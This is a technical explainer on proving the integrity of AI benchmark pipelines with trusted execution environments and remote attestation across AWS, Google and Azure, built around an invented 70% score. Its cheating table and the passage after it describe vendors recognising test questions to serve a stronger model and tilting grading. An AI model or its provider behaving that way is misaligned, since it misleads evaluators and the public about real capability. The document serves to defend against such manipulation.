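# Attesting AI Evaluation Pipelines on Commodity Cloud: Which Steps Can Be Proved, and Why Frontier Inference Needs the Model Vendor

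## What attestation is, and the evaluation pipeline it is applied to

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to someone elsewhere which software it is running. A processor designed for this purpose computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip, and sends the result to be checked. Attestation is most useful to people who rent computers from strangers. For example, a hospital can refuse to send patient records to a cloud server until the server proves that it is running the program the hospital approved.

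In an AI evaluation, someone puts questions to a model, marks the answers and publishes a score. Everyone else sees only the score and has to trust the people who saw the run, who usually have a stake in the result. Attestation can replace some of that trust with a check that an outsider can carry out. How much it replaces depends on which parts of the evaluation ran on attesting hardware.

### An invented example

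Suppose that an organisation, the operator, announces that a certain model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly, and that it drew the 200 at random from a corpus of 10,000. The model is a closed one: only its vendor holds the weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The operator therefore reaches it through the vendor's API, an interface that takes a question over the internet and returns text. The operator runs its own programs on machines rented from a cloud provider. An outsider, the reader, has to decide whether to believe the 70%. (The case is made up, figures and all.)

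Even if everyone is honest, the figure is uncertain by about six points either way, because a sample of 200 gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points. Producing the figure takes five steps.

1. Freeze the corpus. The operator fixes the 10,000 questions and their answers, so that later changes would show.
2. Derive the sample. A program picks 200 questions, starting from a seed, the number that determines all its choices.
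3. Run the model. The program sends each question to the vendor's API, the vendor's machines run the model, and the program stores the reply.
4. Score. Another program compares each reply with the stored answer and counts the matches, here 140.
5. Publish. The operator releases the 70%, with whatever record it chooses to attach.

Every step here except the model's own computation is an orchestration step, which the operator can run wherever it likes. All three companies involved have opportunities to cheat.

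| Step | Operator | Model vendor | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Swaps out questions the model gets wrong | Obtains the corpus early and trains on it | Edits or copies the stored file |
| Sample | Tries many seeds and keeps the luckiest | Learns the 200 in advance and prepares for them | Tampers with the sampling program's memory |
| Run | Asks a different model, or asks repeatedly and keeps the best reply | Recognises the test and serves a better model than customers get | Alters replies as they arrive |
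| Score | Loosens the marking rule, or drops awkward replies from the count | Tilts the marking, if the operator uses the vendor's model as grader | Changes marks in memory |
| Publish | Runs everything ten times and reports one run | Commissions many tests and releases the flattering ones | Replaces a results file that it hosts |

The last column may look paranoid, but some cloud providers sell models of their own.

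Researchers have measured or documented several of these openings. At the first step, *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina et al., 2025) reports subtle edits to questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, that affected models unequally, enough to change their ranking. An evaluator can also inflate a score without altering any question or mark, by drawing samples with many random seeds and reporting only the best result. Suppose a model would answer 64% of the full corpus correctly. Its scores on random samples of 200 questions have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and the best of twenty such samples averages about 70%, roughly 1.9 standard deviations above the model's true score.

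The evaluator also cannot see which model is answering behind the API. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that bill for a large model and covertly serve a smaller one, or a copy with its weights rounded to save memory, and it lists benchmark evasion among the attacks it analyses. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers providers that make the swap on only a fraction of requests, which no single response can reveal. In the invented case, the vendor could recognise the 200 questions and answer them with its best model while serving a cheaper one to paying customers, so the 70% would be the score of a model that nobody can buy.

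Scoring involves less obvious choices. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports two accuracy scores for a small Llama model on MMLU, 51.4% overall and 57.4% without the replies that the program could not parse. An operator with 130 right answers and 14 unparseable replies on 200 questions could report just one score, either 65% of all 200 or 70% of the 186 that parsed. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, tracks 72 pipeline fields, and there is sometimes more than one defensible way to standardize them.

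As for publication, Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a comparison platform before one release and put out the best. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) takes this case from earlier work as its reference point. Because the variants resemble one another, testing 27 of them inflates the top score less than testing 27 independent models would. Under Yang and Chen's illustrative assumptions, the 27 variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. *GardenBench* (2026) treats selective publication by model providers as a well-documented practice and mentions researchers who measured lower scores than the models' makers had reported.

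### Trusted execution environments

On an ordinary rented machine, the cloud provider's hypervisor (the program that divides one physical computer among many customers) can read and rewrite any customer's memory. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of the computer that the hardware closes off from the hypervisor and from the people who control it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE as an environment that provides only "a level of assurance" that outsiders cannot view the data in use inside it, alter that data, or alter the running code. The consortium is an industry body that includes hardware vendors and cloud companies.

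A TEE relies mostly on encryption. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, explains that the processor decrypts data as it comes in from memory, works on it inside the TEE, and encrypts it again on the way out. An enclave is a single TEE in use. The chip makes a new memory key each time an enclave starts and destroys the key when the enclave stops (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). An enclave may hold one program, which developers often have to restructure to fit, or a whole virtual machine with its operating system. The second kind, called a confidential VM, runs existing software without changes to its source code, so it is easier to use for an evaluation pipeline.

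A TEE cannot prevent the cloud provider from shutting it down, and the Confidential Computing Consortium leaves such attacks out of scope. This matters a little more for evaluations than for hospital records, because anyone who can stop a run can choose to stop only those that are going badly.

Running the sampling and scoring programs in an enclave removes most of the entries from the cloud provider's column of the table, but not from the operator's, because the operator wrote the programs. A more serious problem is that the reader has only the operator's word that the enclave exists. Bursell, the Consortium's executive director, explains this in his talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*. If you ask someone you don't trust to run your program inside a TEE, you have no reason to believe him when he says he has done it.

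### One attestation from start to finish

Attestation avoids relying on him by getting the answer from the chip instead. It needs two standard tools. A cryptographic hash turns any file into a short string. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same one. With a digital signature, the holder of a private key signs data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

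In the invented case, the enclave is a confidential VM containing the sampling and scoring programs. The provider's host software copies the disk image into memory, and before anything runs, the hardware computes a hash of what it received, called the measurement, *m*. The initial software then measures the next layer before starting it, and each layer does the same for the one after it, up to the evaluation programs.

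Once running, the software in the enclave generates a fresh key pair, consisting of a public key *pk* and a private key that never leaves the enclave's encrypted memory.

Now a verifier, the party that will check the evidence, sends a challenge: a nonce *n*, which is an unpredictable number that the verifier uses once. The enclave's software hashes *n* and *pk* together and passes the result to the hardware, which signs it along with the measurements and the version *v* of its own firmware. The product is the attestation report:

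report = Sign(chip's private key; *m*, *v*, hash(*n*, *pk*))

Layouts differ between platforms, and some keep the measurements of later layers in separate registers, but the ingredients are much the same.

To establish that a genuine chip produced the report, the verifier checks the signature against the chip's public key and confirms that the chip maker has issued a certificate for that key. It then recomputes the hash of *n* and *pk*, compares *m* with the value it expects, and rejects firmware older than its chosen minimum version. No one sends secrets until every check passes. The secrets, which in the example are the key that decrypts the corpus and the password for the vendor's API, are encrypted so that only the holder of the private key matching *pk* can read them. They have to be sent after launch because, as ANSSI points out, the software image is unencrypted before then, so the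 host could read any secret the operator had packed into it.

The scheme needs both the nonce and the enclave's key. The nonce stops an attacker from saving a report from last month, when the machine ran the approved software, and presenting it today. If the report didn't include the enclave's key, an attacker could forward a valid report from an honest enclave and receive the secrets on a different machine.

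The same key can then sign the evaluation's output. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this for a system that assesses grant applications. A single-session key, authenticated by the attestation report, signs a packet containing the hashes of the input and the output. Schnabl and colleagues bind a benchmark result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the dataset. For the invented operator, the signed packet would contain the hash of the corpus, the seed, the hash of the 200 replies, and the count of 140. The cloud provider can still replace the results file on its server, but it cannot produce a valid signature for the new one.

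### Attester, verifier and relying party

Chip makers and clouds have their own names for all this. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) provides the common vocabulary and sets out an architecture called RATS, for remote attestation procedures. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document, so it defines roles and terms and leaves the message formats to others.

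The attester, here the confidential VM on its chip, produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence and issues a result, which the relying party acts on. In an evaluation, the relying party is the reader, who must decide whether to believe the 70%. The verifier also relies on an endorser, normally the chip maker, to vouch for the hardware's keys, and on a reference value provider to supply the measurements it should expect.

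One person can hold several roles. A reader with the technical skill can act as their own verifier, while other readers have to trust one. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways of getting evidence to a verifier. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and sends it to a verifier of its own choosing. The background-check model suits a sceptical reader better, because in the passport model the operator chooses the verifier.

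This scheme works less well for published evaluations, because a nonce proves freshness only to whoever chose it. Someone who reads the evaluation six months later did not choose the nonce and cannot challenge an enclave that no longer exists. A signed timestamp is the obvious substitute, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own. The grant-assessment proposal therefore adds a timestamp from an outside authority. The exact hour matters less for a score than for a live service, because the reader mainly wants to know that the operator fixed the corpus and the seed before seeing any answers.

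### What a measurement identifies

If the report passes these checks, the reader knows that a genuine chip ran software with a particular measurement. That measurement is a hash, and *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) repeats a point two security researchers made in 2004, that a hash identifies a program but doesn't guarantee anything about what the program does. If the operator supplies both the program and the expected measurement, a match shows only that the operator ran the program it supplied.

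To learn what the number means, the reader needs the source code and a reproducible build, a build process that gives bit-for-bit identical files to everyone who repeats it. Someone reads the code to check that it samples and scores as described, then builds it and computes the measurement of the result. If their number equals the one in the attestation report, the code they read is the code that the chip loaded. *Dstack* (2025), which describes a framework for running software in enclaves, explains that attestation alone proves which finished file is running, but cannot prove that the file came from the source code its developers published. Not every reader has to rebuild the code. Trask and colleagues observe that one honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

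In practice most projects skip this. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 TEE deployments and could reproduce the measurements of ten, three of them only after the developers supplied unpublished details. For 77% of the deployments, the developers had not published both source code and a reference to compare a build with, so the researchers could not attempt a reproduction. The technical causes they traced were mostly mundane. One Microsoft framework gave the right measurement only when the researchers built it in a folder with the same path as on Microsoft's build server. Two other products generated a new security certificate during every build and included it in the measured file, so the measurements of two builds could never match.

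The sample leans heavily towards one older Intel technology and includes academic prototypes, so the 91% failure rate may overstate the risk for a new project. Among the non-academic projects, 43% of those using tools that pin every dependency to an exact version succeeded, though there were only seven of them, compared with 5% of those with no identifiable build system. Sampling and scoring programs can be short, and the operator controls how it builds them. If an operator publishes an attested score without a reproducible build, others can't check the score.

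Some operators will want to keep their code private. Imamura proposes compiling and auditing private code inside additional enclaves that run public software, so that outsiders get a signed statement about the code without seeing it. Such a statement can show, for example, whether a scanner found known flaws. For two pages of scoring rules, though, it is a weaker substitute for reading the code.

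The evaluation programs also depend on the layers beneath them, which are an operating system, startup software, the chip's firmware and the chip itself. A fault in any of these can undo the guarantee. Together, the layers form the trusted computing base (TCB). ANSSI divides it into the manufacturer's part and the user's part, and warns that cloud providers often add their own software to the user's part. What the TCB permits after launch matters as much as what it contains. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, where an administrator waits until the report has gone out, then logs in and changes the code. The measurement was accurate when the chip took it, but it no longer describes the code that is running. A reader's expected values should therefore describe a system that does not accept remote logins.

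### Integrity, confidentiality, correctness and validity

The word "attestation" is used more loosely outside this field. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains it as technical assurance about a system's properties, such as an AI model's performance, fairness, robustness and transparency, and lists corporate governance software alongside chips with TEEs. Hardware attestation provides no assurance about any of these properties. Readers could easily assume that an "attested evaluation" does, so it helps to ask which of four different claims the evidence supports.

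Integrity means that this code ran, unaltered, and produced this output. For the invented operator, it means that the published sampling program picked the 200 questions from the stated seed, that the published scoring program counted 140 matches, and that nobody edited the numbers in between. It covers only what happens inside the enclave. The programs sent 200 questions to the vendor's address and got 200 replies, but nothing in the attestation report identifies the model that wrote them. Integrity also covers only one run at a time. Imamura notes that a developer can run many attested audits and disclose only the favourable ones, so a verdict does not mean that no audit ever failed. The operator could try twenty seeds, get a valid attestation report for each, and publish only one.

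Confidentiality means that outsiders could not read the data. The cloud provider could not read the corpus or the API password, but the vendor receives the 200 questions in plain text because it has to answer them.

Attestation supports these two claims only if the reader trusts the chip maker and the TCB. Trask and colleagues present this condition favourably, saying that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break the guarantee. ANSSI is much more pessimistic. It considers the technology too weak to stop a hostile administrator who mounts targeted attacks, and notes that researchers have regularly circumvented it. The two assessments concern different attackers. Attestation strongly deters an operator who is merely tempted to shade a score, since few people would mount a hardware attack to move a benchmark result by five points. Cheating is more valuable when the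 result decides whether a company may release a dangerous model, so ANSSI's caution carries more weight in that case.

Attestation does not prove that code is correct, meaning that it does what it should. Suppose the scoring program looks for the letter of the right option anywhere in the reply, and so gives a mark to "the answer is certainly not B" when the answer is B. The enclave will run that program as written and sign the inflated total. ANSSI notes that TEEs in general do nothing for an application that is itself faulty. With attestation, though, a reader who finds the bug in the published code knows that the same bug was in the run, and can rescore the replies if the operator has released them.

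A test is valid if it measures what it claims to measure, which even perfect code cannot guarantee. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warn that benchmark scores often mix the ability being tested with others that the task requires. A bug-fixing score, for example, may depend on whether a model can read across many files. Leaked questions also undermine validity, and Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of benchmark leakage for roughly half of the 31 models it tested. If the invented vendor had trained on the corpus, the 140 would be an accurate count of answers that the model remembered.

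## Choosing a cloud environment for the steps around the model

Drawing 200 questions and counting matches takes little computing power, so the invented operator needs only an ordinary rented processor. Confidential graphics processors matter only to an operator who also runs the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all rent processors that produce attestation reports. Their products differ in how much of the operator's software the report identifies and, more importantly, in whose key signs it.

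### What each cloud rents out

Nitro Enclaves is the oldest of AWS's three options. The customer rents a virtual machine on AWS's EC2 service and sets aside part of its processor and memory as an enclave that even the machine's administrator cannot enter. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, an enclave has no persistent storage, no remote login and no network, only a local connection to its parent machine. A program inside the enclave therefore has to send encrypted traffic through the parent to reach a model vendor's API. One parent can hold up to four enclaves, which stop when the parent stops.

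The report on a Nitro enclave contains several hashes, stored in numbered platform configuration registers (PCRs). According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, PCR0 covers the whole image file, PCR1 the operating system's kernel, and PCR2 the application. PCR3 and PCR4 identify the parent machine's access role and ID, and PCR8 identifies the certificate that signed the image.

EC2 instance attestation, which AWS launched in September 2025, covers a whole virtual machine with normal network and disk access. AWS (2025) explains that customers could already lock their own administrators out of an EC2 machine but could not prove this to anyone. The new proof combines an Attestable AMI with NitroTPM, a virtual security chip. An Attestable AMI is a machine image whose boot file contains the hashes of the code that loads after it, so a single hash of the boot file also identifies that code. NitroTPM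 records the boot file's hash at startup and reports it on request.

AWS also rents machines that use SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential VMs. According to AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances*, it is available only on the m6a, c6a and r6a machine families and, on hardware shared with other customers, only in Ohio and Ireland. A customer who rents a whole physical server can use it in any commercial region. The AMD processor hashes the machine's memory at launch. On EC2 that memory holds the firmware that runs before the customer's disk image loads, so the hash identifies the firmware but not the evaluation programs. To make AMD's signature cover the programs, an operator has to extend the chain of measurements itself. The operator cannot use a Nitro enclave inside the machine for this, because AWS does not support the combination.

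Google's Confidential Space suits evaluation programs better. It runs one container, a program packaged with everything it needs, on a stripped-down operating system inside a confidential VM. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview*, the measurements cover the boot components, the kernel, the container and its configuration. The customer chooses between Intel's TDX and AMD's older SEV, which encrypts memory but lacks SEV-SNP's protection against a host that rewrites it. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists 21 zones for TDX on its C3 machines. Google also rents confidential VMs with SEV-SNP in 12 zones, but not as part of Confidential Space.

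Azure offers confidential VMs on SEV-SNP and TDX, and confidential containers on SEV-SNP. In the VMs, Microsoft's firmware runs beneath the customer's operating system. The chip's hash covers this firmware, which provides a virtual security chip to measure everything above it. For containers, the chip's report includes the hash of a policy that lists which containers may run. A verifier also has to recognise Microsoft's keys. Anjuna's *Attestation configuration*, the manual for a commercial product that manages confidential machines, describes a built-in list of key digests that identify reports from trusted Azure VMs. Anjuna updates the list when Microsoft changes its keys, so a verifier with an old list could reject a valid report.

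| Environment | What the report measures | Who signs | Who usually verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro Enclaves | Image file, kernel and application | AWS | AWS's key service, or a verifier the customer writes |
| EC2 instance attestation | Boot file that fixes the rest of the image, and its command line | AWS | The same |
| SEV-SNP on EC2 | Firmware and initial processor state | AMD's chip | Anyone, with AMD's certificates |
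| Confidential Space on AMD SEV | Boot components, kernel, container and its configuration | Google | Google |
| Confidential Space on Intel TDX | The same | Intel's chip | Google or Intel |
| Azure confidential VMs | Microsoft's firmware, then the operating system | AMD's or Intel's chip, then Microsoft's virtual chip | Microsoft, or the customer |
| Azure confidential containers | Base machine and container policy | AMD's chip | Microsoft, or the customer |

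| Environment | Network | Disk | Memory | Hourly cost on top of an ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro Enclaves | Only through the parent | None | A share of the parent's | None |
| EC2 instance attestation | Yes | Yes | The whole machine's | None |
| SEV-SNP on EC2 | Yes | Yes | Up to 128 GiB | 10% of the on-demand price on shared hardware, none on dedicated servers |
| Confidential Space on AMD SEV | Yes | Temporary, encrypted | The whole machine's | $0.0055 per virtual processor and $0.0007 per GiB |
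| Confidential Space on Intel TDX | Yes | Temporary, encrypted | Up to 704 GB on C3 | A similar surcharge at separate rates |
| Azure confidential VMs | Yes | Yes | Depends on the size chosen | Separate price list for confidential sizes |
| Azure confidential containers | Yes | Temporary | Depends on the size chosen | Separate rates per processor and per GB |

Cost should not decide which environment to use. The Confidential VM surcharge for a machine with four virtual processors and 16 GiB of memory is 3.4 cents an hour at the on-demand rates in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing*. Programs that mostly wait for a vendor's API to respond will rarely need a larger machine.

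### Whose signature the reader has to trust

For Nitro Enclaves and EC2 instance attestation, AWS designs the isolation hardware, writes the hypervisor, runs the data centre and signs the report. If the operator uses AWS's key service, AWS also verifies the report. Attestation therefore gives a reader who distrusts the operator a strong guarantee, but only if the reader trusts AWS.

SEV-SNP and TDX reports lead back to AMD or Intel instead. A cloud provider that wanted to forge such a report would have to steal a key, find a flaw in the chip or tamper with it physically. (It does have the chip in its building, and a later section takes up physical attacks.)

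AWS says it has shut its own staff out of the machines its customers use. Since 2017 it has built EC2 machines on the Nitro System, which moves storage and networking onto separate cards and leaves a small hypervisor that nobody can log in to. Staff maintain the machines through a fixed set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to examine the design. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori lists seven claims that NCC affirmed, including that no employee can log in to a host or deploy code directly onto one. In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026) adds that the limits on staff access are part of AWS's service terms, so a breach would also break a contract.

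The newest part of the case is the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component of the hypervisor that controls all access to customers' memory. Saidi announces in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that it now runs on every machine with AWS's Graviton5 processor and that AWS has formally verified it, meaning AWS proved properties of the code mathematically instead of testing samples of its behaviour. A computer has checked the proofs and models, which run to about 330,000 lines. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report that the proofs show that a virtual machine's private state stays hidden from other virtual machines and that operations on those machines cannot alter it.

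This makes an accidental leak between customers much less likely. The proof covers starting, running and stopping a virtual machine, but Chong and colleagues list device management and a virtual interrupt controller as future work. It also assumes that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct. AWS plans to open the source code and the proofs to third parties, but for now outsiders mostly have AWS's description of them.

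The more basic objection is that a reader can't tell from a report whether the verified code was running. None of the hashes that AWS lists for an enclave covers the hypervisor. For whole machines, AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that PCR0 and PCR1, which would normally measure the first code to run, always hold constant values so that AWS can update that code. The NCC review has a similar limit. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes it as an architecture review of the design, which NCC carried out in the last quarter of 2022, so it can't establish what a particular server ran four years later. All of this evidence bears on bugs and rogue employees, but AWS as a company could still sign a false report, by choice or on a government's orders.

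How much that matters depends on the model under test. AWS has little to gain from helping an unrelated party inflate a score, but Amazon sells its own Nova models and is a major investor in Anthropic. Google makes Gemini and has also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI. None of the three is neutral about every model, so an operator should at least avoid relying on a company's signature for the score of that company's model.

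Confidential Space on AMD SEV has the same weakness as Nitro. A virtual security chip that is part of Google's infrastructure signs the measurements. If Gemini were tested there, Google would make the model, host the machine, sign the report and verify it through its own attestation service. The 2026 double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used Confidential Space. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* recommends the Intel version to customers who want a hardware root of trust.

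### Intel Trust Authority as a separate verifier

Even with Intel's chip signing, a customer who uses Google's own service to check the report still has to trust Google for that check. The customer can instead use Intel Trust Authority, an attestation service that Intel runs. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced in June 2026 that it was generally available for Confidential Space. It works only with the TDX version.

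When the confidential VM starts, a program called the launcher downloads the operator's container, measures it, and collects evidence from the Intel chip and the virtual security chip. It sends the measurement and evidence to Intel's verification service. According to Intel (2025), the service makes the usual verifier's checks, comparing the firmware and operating system with known-good values, and returns a signed token, a short file listing the results. Whoever holds the corpus or its key can read the token and decide whether to release the corpus or key.

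That key can be held outside Google's cloud. Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025), in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, tested a setup in which Google ran the machine, Intel verified it, and AWS held the encrypted data and the keys. Their review, which Google commissioned from NCC Group, found no major vulnerabilities, only low-severity weaknesses such as missing kernel hardening.

Customers who use Intel's service still have to trust Google to some extent, because Google supplies and signs the known-good values and updates them with each new operating system image. Customers also cannot see the policy that Intel applies to those values. Intel therefore goes a little too far in its guide when it says that the service removes Google from the trust boundary, and so do Pey and colleagues when they say that it ends the need for implicit trust in Google. Their list of threats includes an insider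 who alters the stored values so that Intel's service accepts modified firmware. However, they judge that corrupting Intel's service alone would not be enough, because the attacker would also need an accomplice at Google. The service is therefore a real improvement against an attacker outside both companies, who would need two accomplices instead of one.

Among these environments, Confidential Space on TDX with Intel's verifier requires the least trust in the cloud provider while still measuring the evaluation programs. If the reader distrusts only the operator, AWS's instance attestation works equally well.

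### One deployment, step by step

EC2 instance attestation is a good example because it closely follows the scheme in the previous section. Suppose a university wrote the 10,000 questions and wants only the operator's programs to read them, not the operator's staff or anyone else. It can use AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), which stores keys and uses them on a customer's behalf under rules the customer writes.

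1. Build the image. The operator writes a description of the machine, containing the sampling and scoring programs and no means of logging in, and builds an Attestable AMI from it. The corpus stays out of the image.

2. Record its measurement. The build produces the reference measurements. The two that matter here are PCR4, the hash of the boot file, and PCR12, the hash of the command line that the boot file receives. The operator publishes them with the source code, and the university repeats the build to see whether it gets the same values.

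3. Write the key-release policy. The university encrypts the corpus with a data key, then has KMS encrypt that data key under a second key, which never leaves KMS. It attaches a policy to the second key. With invented hashes and in simplified form, the policy reads:

```
Allow Decrypt only if the attestation report has
    PCR4  = 5c1e07...
    PCR12 = a07b93...
```

4. Launch. The operator starts an EC2 machine from the image, with NitroTPM switched on.

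5. Obtain the report. A program on the machine generates a key pair and requests a report that includes the public key. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* (2025) gives the command, which can also add a nonce and a field of the customer's own data.

6. Receive the key. The program sends KMS the encrypted data key together with the report. KMS compares the measurements in the report with the policy. If they match, it decrypts the data key and returns it encrypted under the public key in the report, as AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* explains. The program then decrypts the corpus and draws the sample.

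If the operator changes one line of the scoring program, PCR4 changes and KMS denies the request. This constrains the operator only if the university controls the key, because an operator that owned the key could rewrite its policy, run a different program, and restore the policy afterwards.

Successful key release also proves nothing to the reader, who sees neither the request nor KMS's decision, so the operator has to save an attestation report for publication too. Readers will want the nonce and the custom data field, both of which KMS ignores, so it makes sense to request a separate report once the results exist.

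The same steps work on Confidential Space, with different names. The recorded measurement is the hash of the container image, and the university writes conditions on the contents of the token. With KMS, someone who steals the report can't read the reply, because it is encrypted to the enclave's key. On Confidential Space, the token grants access to whoever holds it, and Pey and colleagues list its theft among the threats. Google limits the damage by making tokens short-lived and narrow in scope.

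### Errors that leave a valid signature

The most likely failures are configuration mistakes. In most of them, the hardware works properly and the report is accurate, but the policy for accepting it is too lax.

Remote login, which Trask and colleagues warned about, is the simplest case. An Attestable AMI with a login service installed still has a valid measurement, and the report will match it, so only someone who reads the image description will notice the login service. AWS leaves the choice to allow login to the customer, though it supplies a sample image description with no interactive access.

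Debug modes let developers see inside an enclave, which defeats its purpose. A Nitro enclave in debug mode reports all-zero PCR values, so it fails an ordinary policy check. A custom verifier should still reject zeros explicitly, in case someone has copied them into the list of expected values. Google supplies a separate debug version of the Confidential Space operating system, and Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* states that it gives the operator remote login and full control of the machine. The container has the same hash on the debug version, so a policy that checks only that hash will release the corpus to a machine the operator can read.

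Pey and colleagues found no existing control against that mistake and asked for clearer guidance. The remedy is to add two conditions. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* shows how to require that debugging has been disabled since boot, and that the operating system has a support label, such as STABLE, which debug versions never get. The mistake is easy to make because the sample launch command in Intel's guide starts a debug image and redirects the program's output to a log, and an operator might well copy it.

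An evaluation policy should check the hash of the code, even though every bug fix will then require a new policy. For Nitro Enclaves, AWS recommends checking PCR3 and PCR8 together, which identify the parent machine's role and the certificate that signed the image, because such a policy keeps working when the customer updates the image. That is convenient for a company protecting its own data, but in an evaluation it lets the operator sign a new scoring program with the same certificate and pass the check. PCR7 on whole EC2 machines has the same drawback, since it identifies the rules for which signed boot files may run, and old images signed with the same certificate continue to pass.

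A customer can also create a KMS key without writing a policy for it. AWS then applies a default policy that gives the owning account full access, including decryption without attestation.

Unmeasured settings are harder to spot because the code itself matches what the reader approved. On EC2, a policy that checks PCR4 but not PCR12 lets the operator change the boot file's command line. Neither value covers settings that a program fetches after startup. If the scoring program reads its marking threshold from a file that the operator can edit, the report will look the same whatever the threshold is.

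Confidential Space handles this more carefully. By default, the operator cannot use launch settings to change the container's start command or its environment variables, which are named values that a program reads when it starts. The container's author can permit exceptions, as Google Cloud's *Launch policies* describes. In an evaluation, the author and the operator are usually the same organisation, which can therefore lift the restriction. The launcher measures the container's configuration, but a reader who compares only the container's hash will miss an altered variable. It is safest to build every setting that can affect the score into the image. If a value has to be supplied later, as a seed might, the program should include it in its signed output.

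Finally, an image that satisfies a policy today may not satisfy it later, because Google's labels expire. An image keeps the LATEST label for about a month, so a policy that requires it can cut off a long evaluation halfway through. STABLE is meant to last about six months, and from April 2027 Google will remove it when that period ends. If an operator then repeats a test a year later with the same operating system image, the image will fail a policy that requires STABLE. Someone will have to decide whether keeping the image the same is worth running an unsupported system.

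## Freezing the corpus and deriving the sample

The first two steps of the pipeline are the easiest to prove, and they often need no enclave. Both are short, deterministic computations, so if the corpus is public, a reader can repeat them on a laptop. But repeating them doesn't show when the operator made its choices. If the operator edited the corpus after seeing the model's answers, or picked the seed after seeing which questions it would select, the published files would still match. The operator therefore has to publicly timestamp each choice before it can tell which option would favor it.

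### Reducing 10,000 questions to one hash

Two people who hash the same question get different results if one copy has Windows line endings and the other doesn't. So the operator first fixes a canonical form, which settles the character encoding, the line endings and the order of the fields in each record. The operator then gives every item a fixed-length ID and sorts the items by the raw bytes of their IDs, because alphabetical order can change with a computer's language settings. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) presents NoCherry, a protocol for this kind of work. The paper specifies the encoding down to the width of the integers and publishes test vectors (inputs with their correct outputs), so that independently written programs agree on every byte.

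Next, the operator hashes each item. A plain hash is risky if the corpus is secret, because anyone who suspects that it contains a particular exam question can hash that question and look for a match. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this with a salt, a random 32-byte string that the operator draws for each item and keeps to itself:

```
h = SHA-256(item)
c = SHA-256(tag || salt || h)
```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function with a 32-byte output, the double bar joins strings, and the tag is a fixed label. The operator can later open an item by revealing its text and salt.

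A Merkle tree combines the item hashes into one by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, is left. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an exact rule for doing this in public logs of website certificates. Each leaf is the hash of the byte 0x00 followed by the entry, and each node above is the hash of the byte 0x01 followed by its two children. The different prefixes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. If the number of items isn't a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two below it, so 10,000 items split into 8,192 on the left and 1,808 on the right.

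The operator proves that a question belongs to the corpus by supplying an inclusion proof, which consists of the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The reader hashes upwards from the question and compares the result with the root. A question among the first 8,192 needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes at 32 bytes each. The other questions need 12 or 8 hashes. Inclusion proofs for all 200 sampled questions total at most 90 kB.

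The tree doesn't save much at this size, because a plain list of all 10,000 hashes takes only 320 kB. Karamuk and colleagues publish the list and leave a tree for future work. A tree is more useful with millions of items, or when a program has to check single questions against a value small enough to build into its image. The salts are still needed with a tree, because an inclusion proof contains the hash of the neighbouring item.

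The root is a commitment, a published hash that fixes data without revealing it. If the operator later changes even one character of a question, the corpus will produce a different root.

### Publishing the root with a date

If the root appears only on the operator's own website, the operator can replace it. Publishing it in a transparency log is safer. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes such logs as append-only records in which outsiders can easily detect any change to an old entry. Its example is the log for the Go programming language, which stores a hash of every module. If the log is a growing Merkle tree, a short consistency proof can show that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged.

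Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator could show different people different versions of the log, so users have to trust the operator to some extent. Witnesses, independent parties that keep checking the log, reduce that risk.

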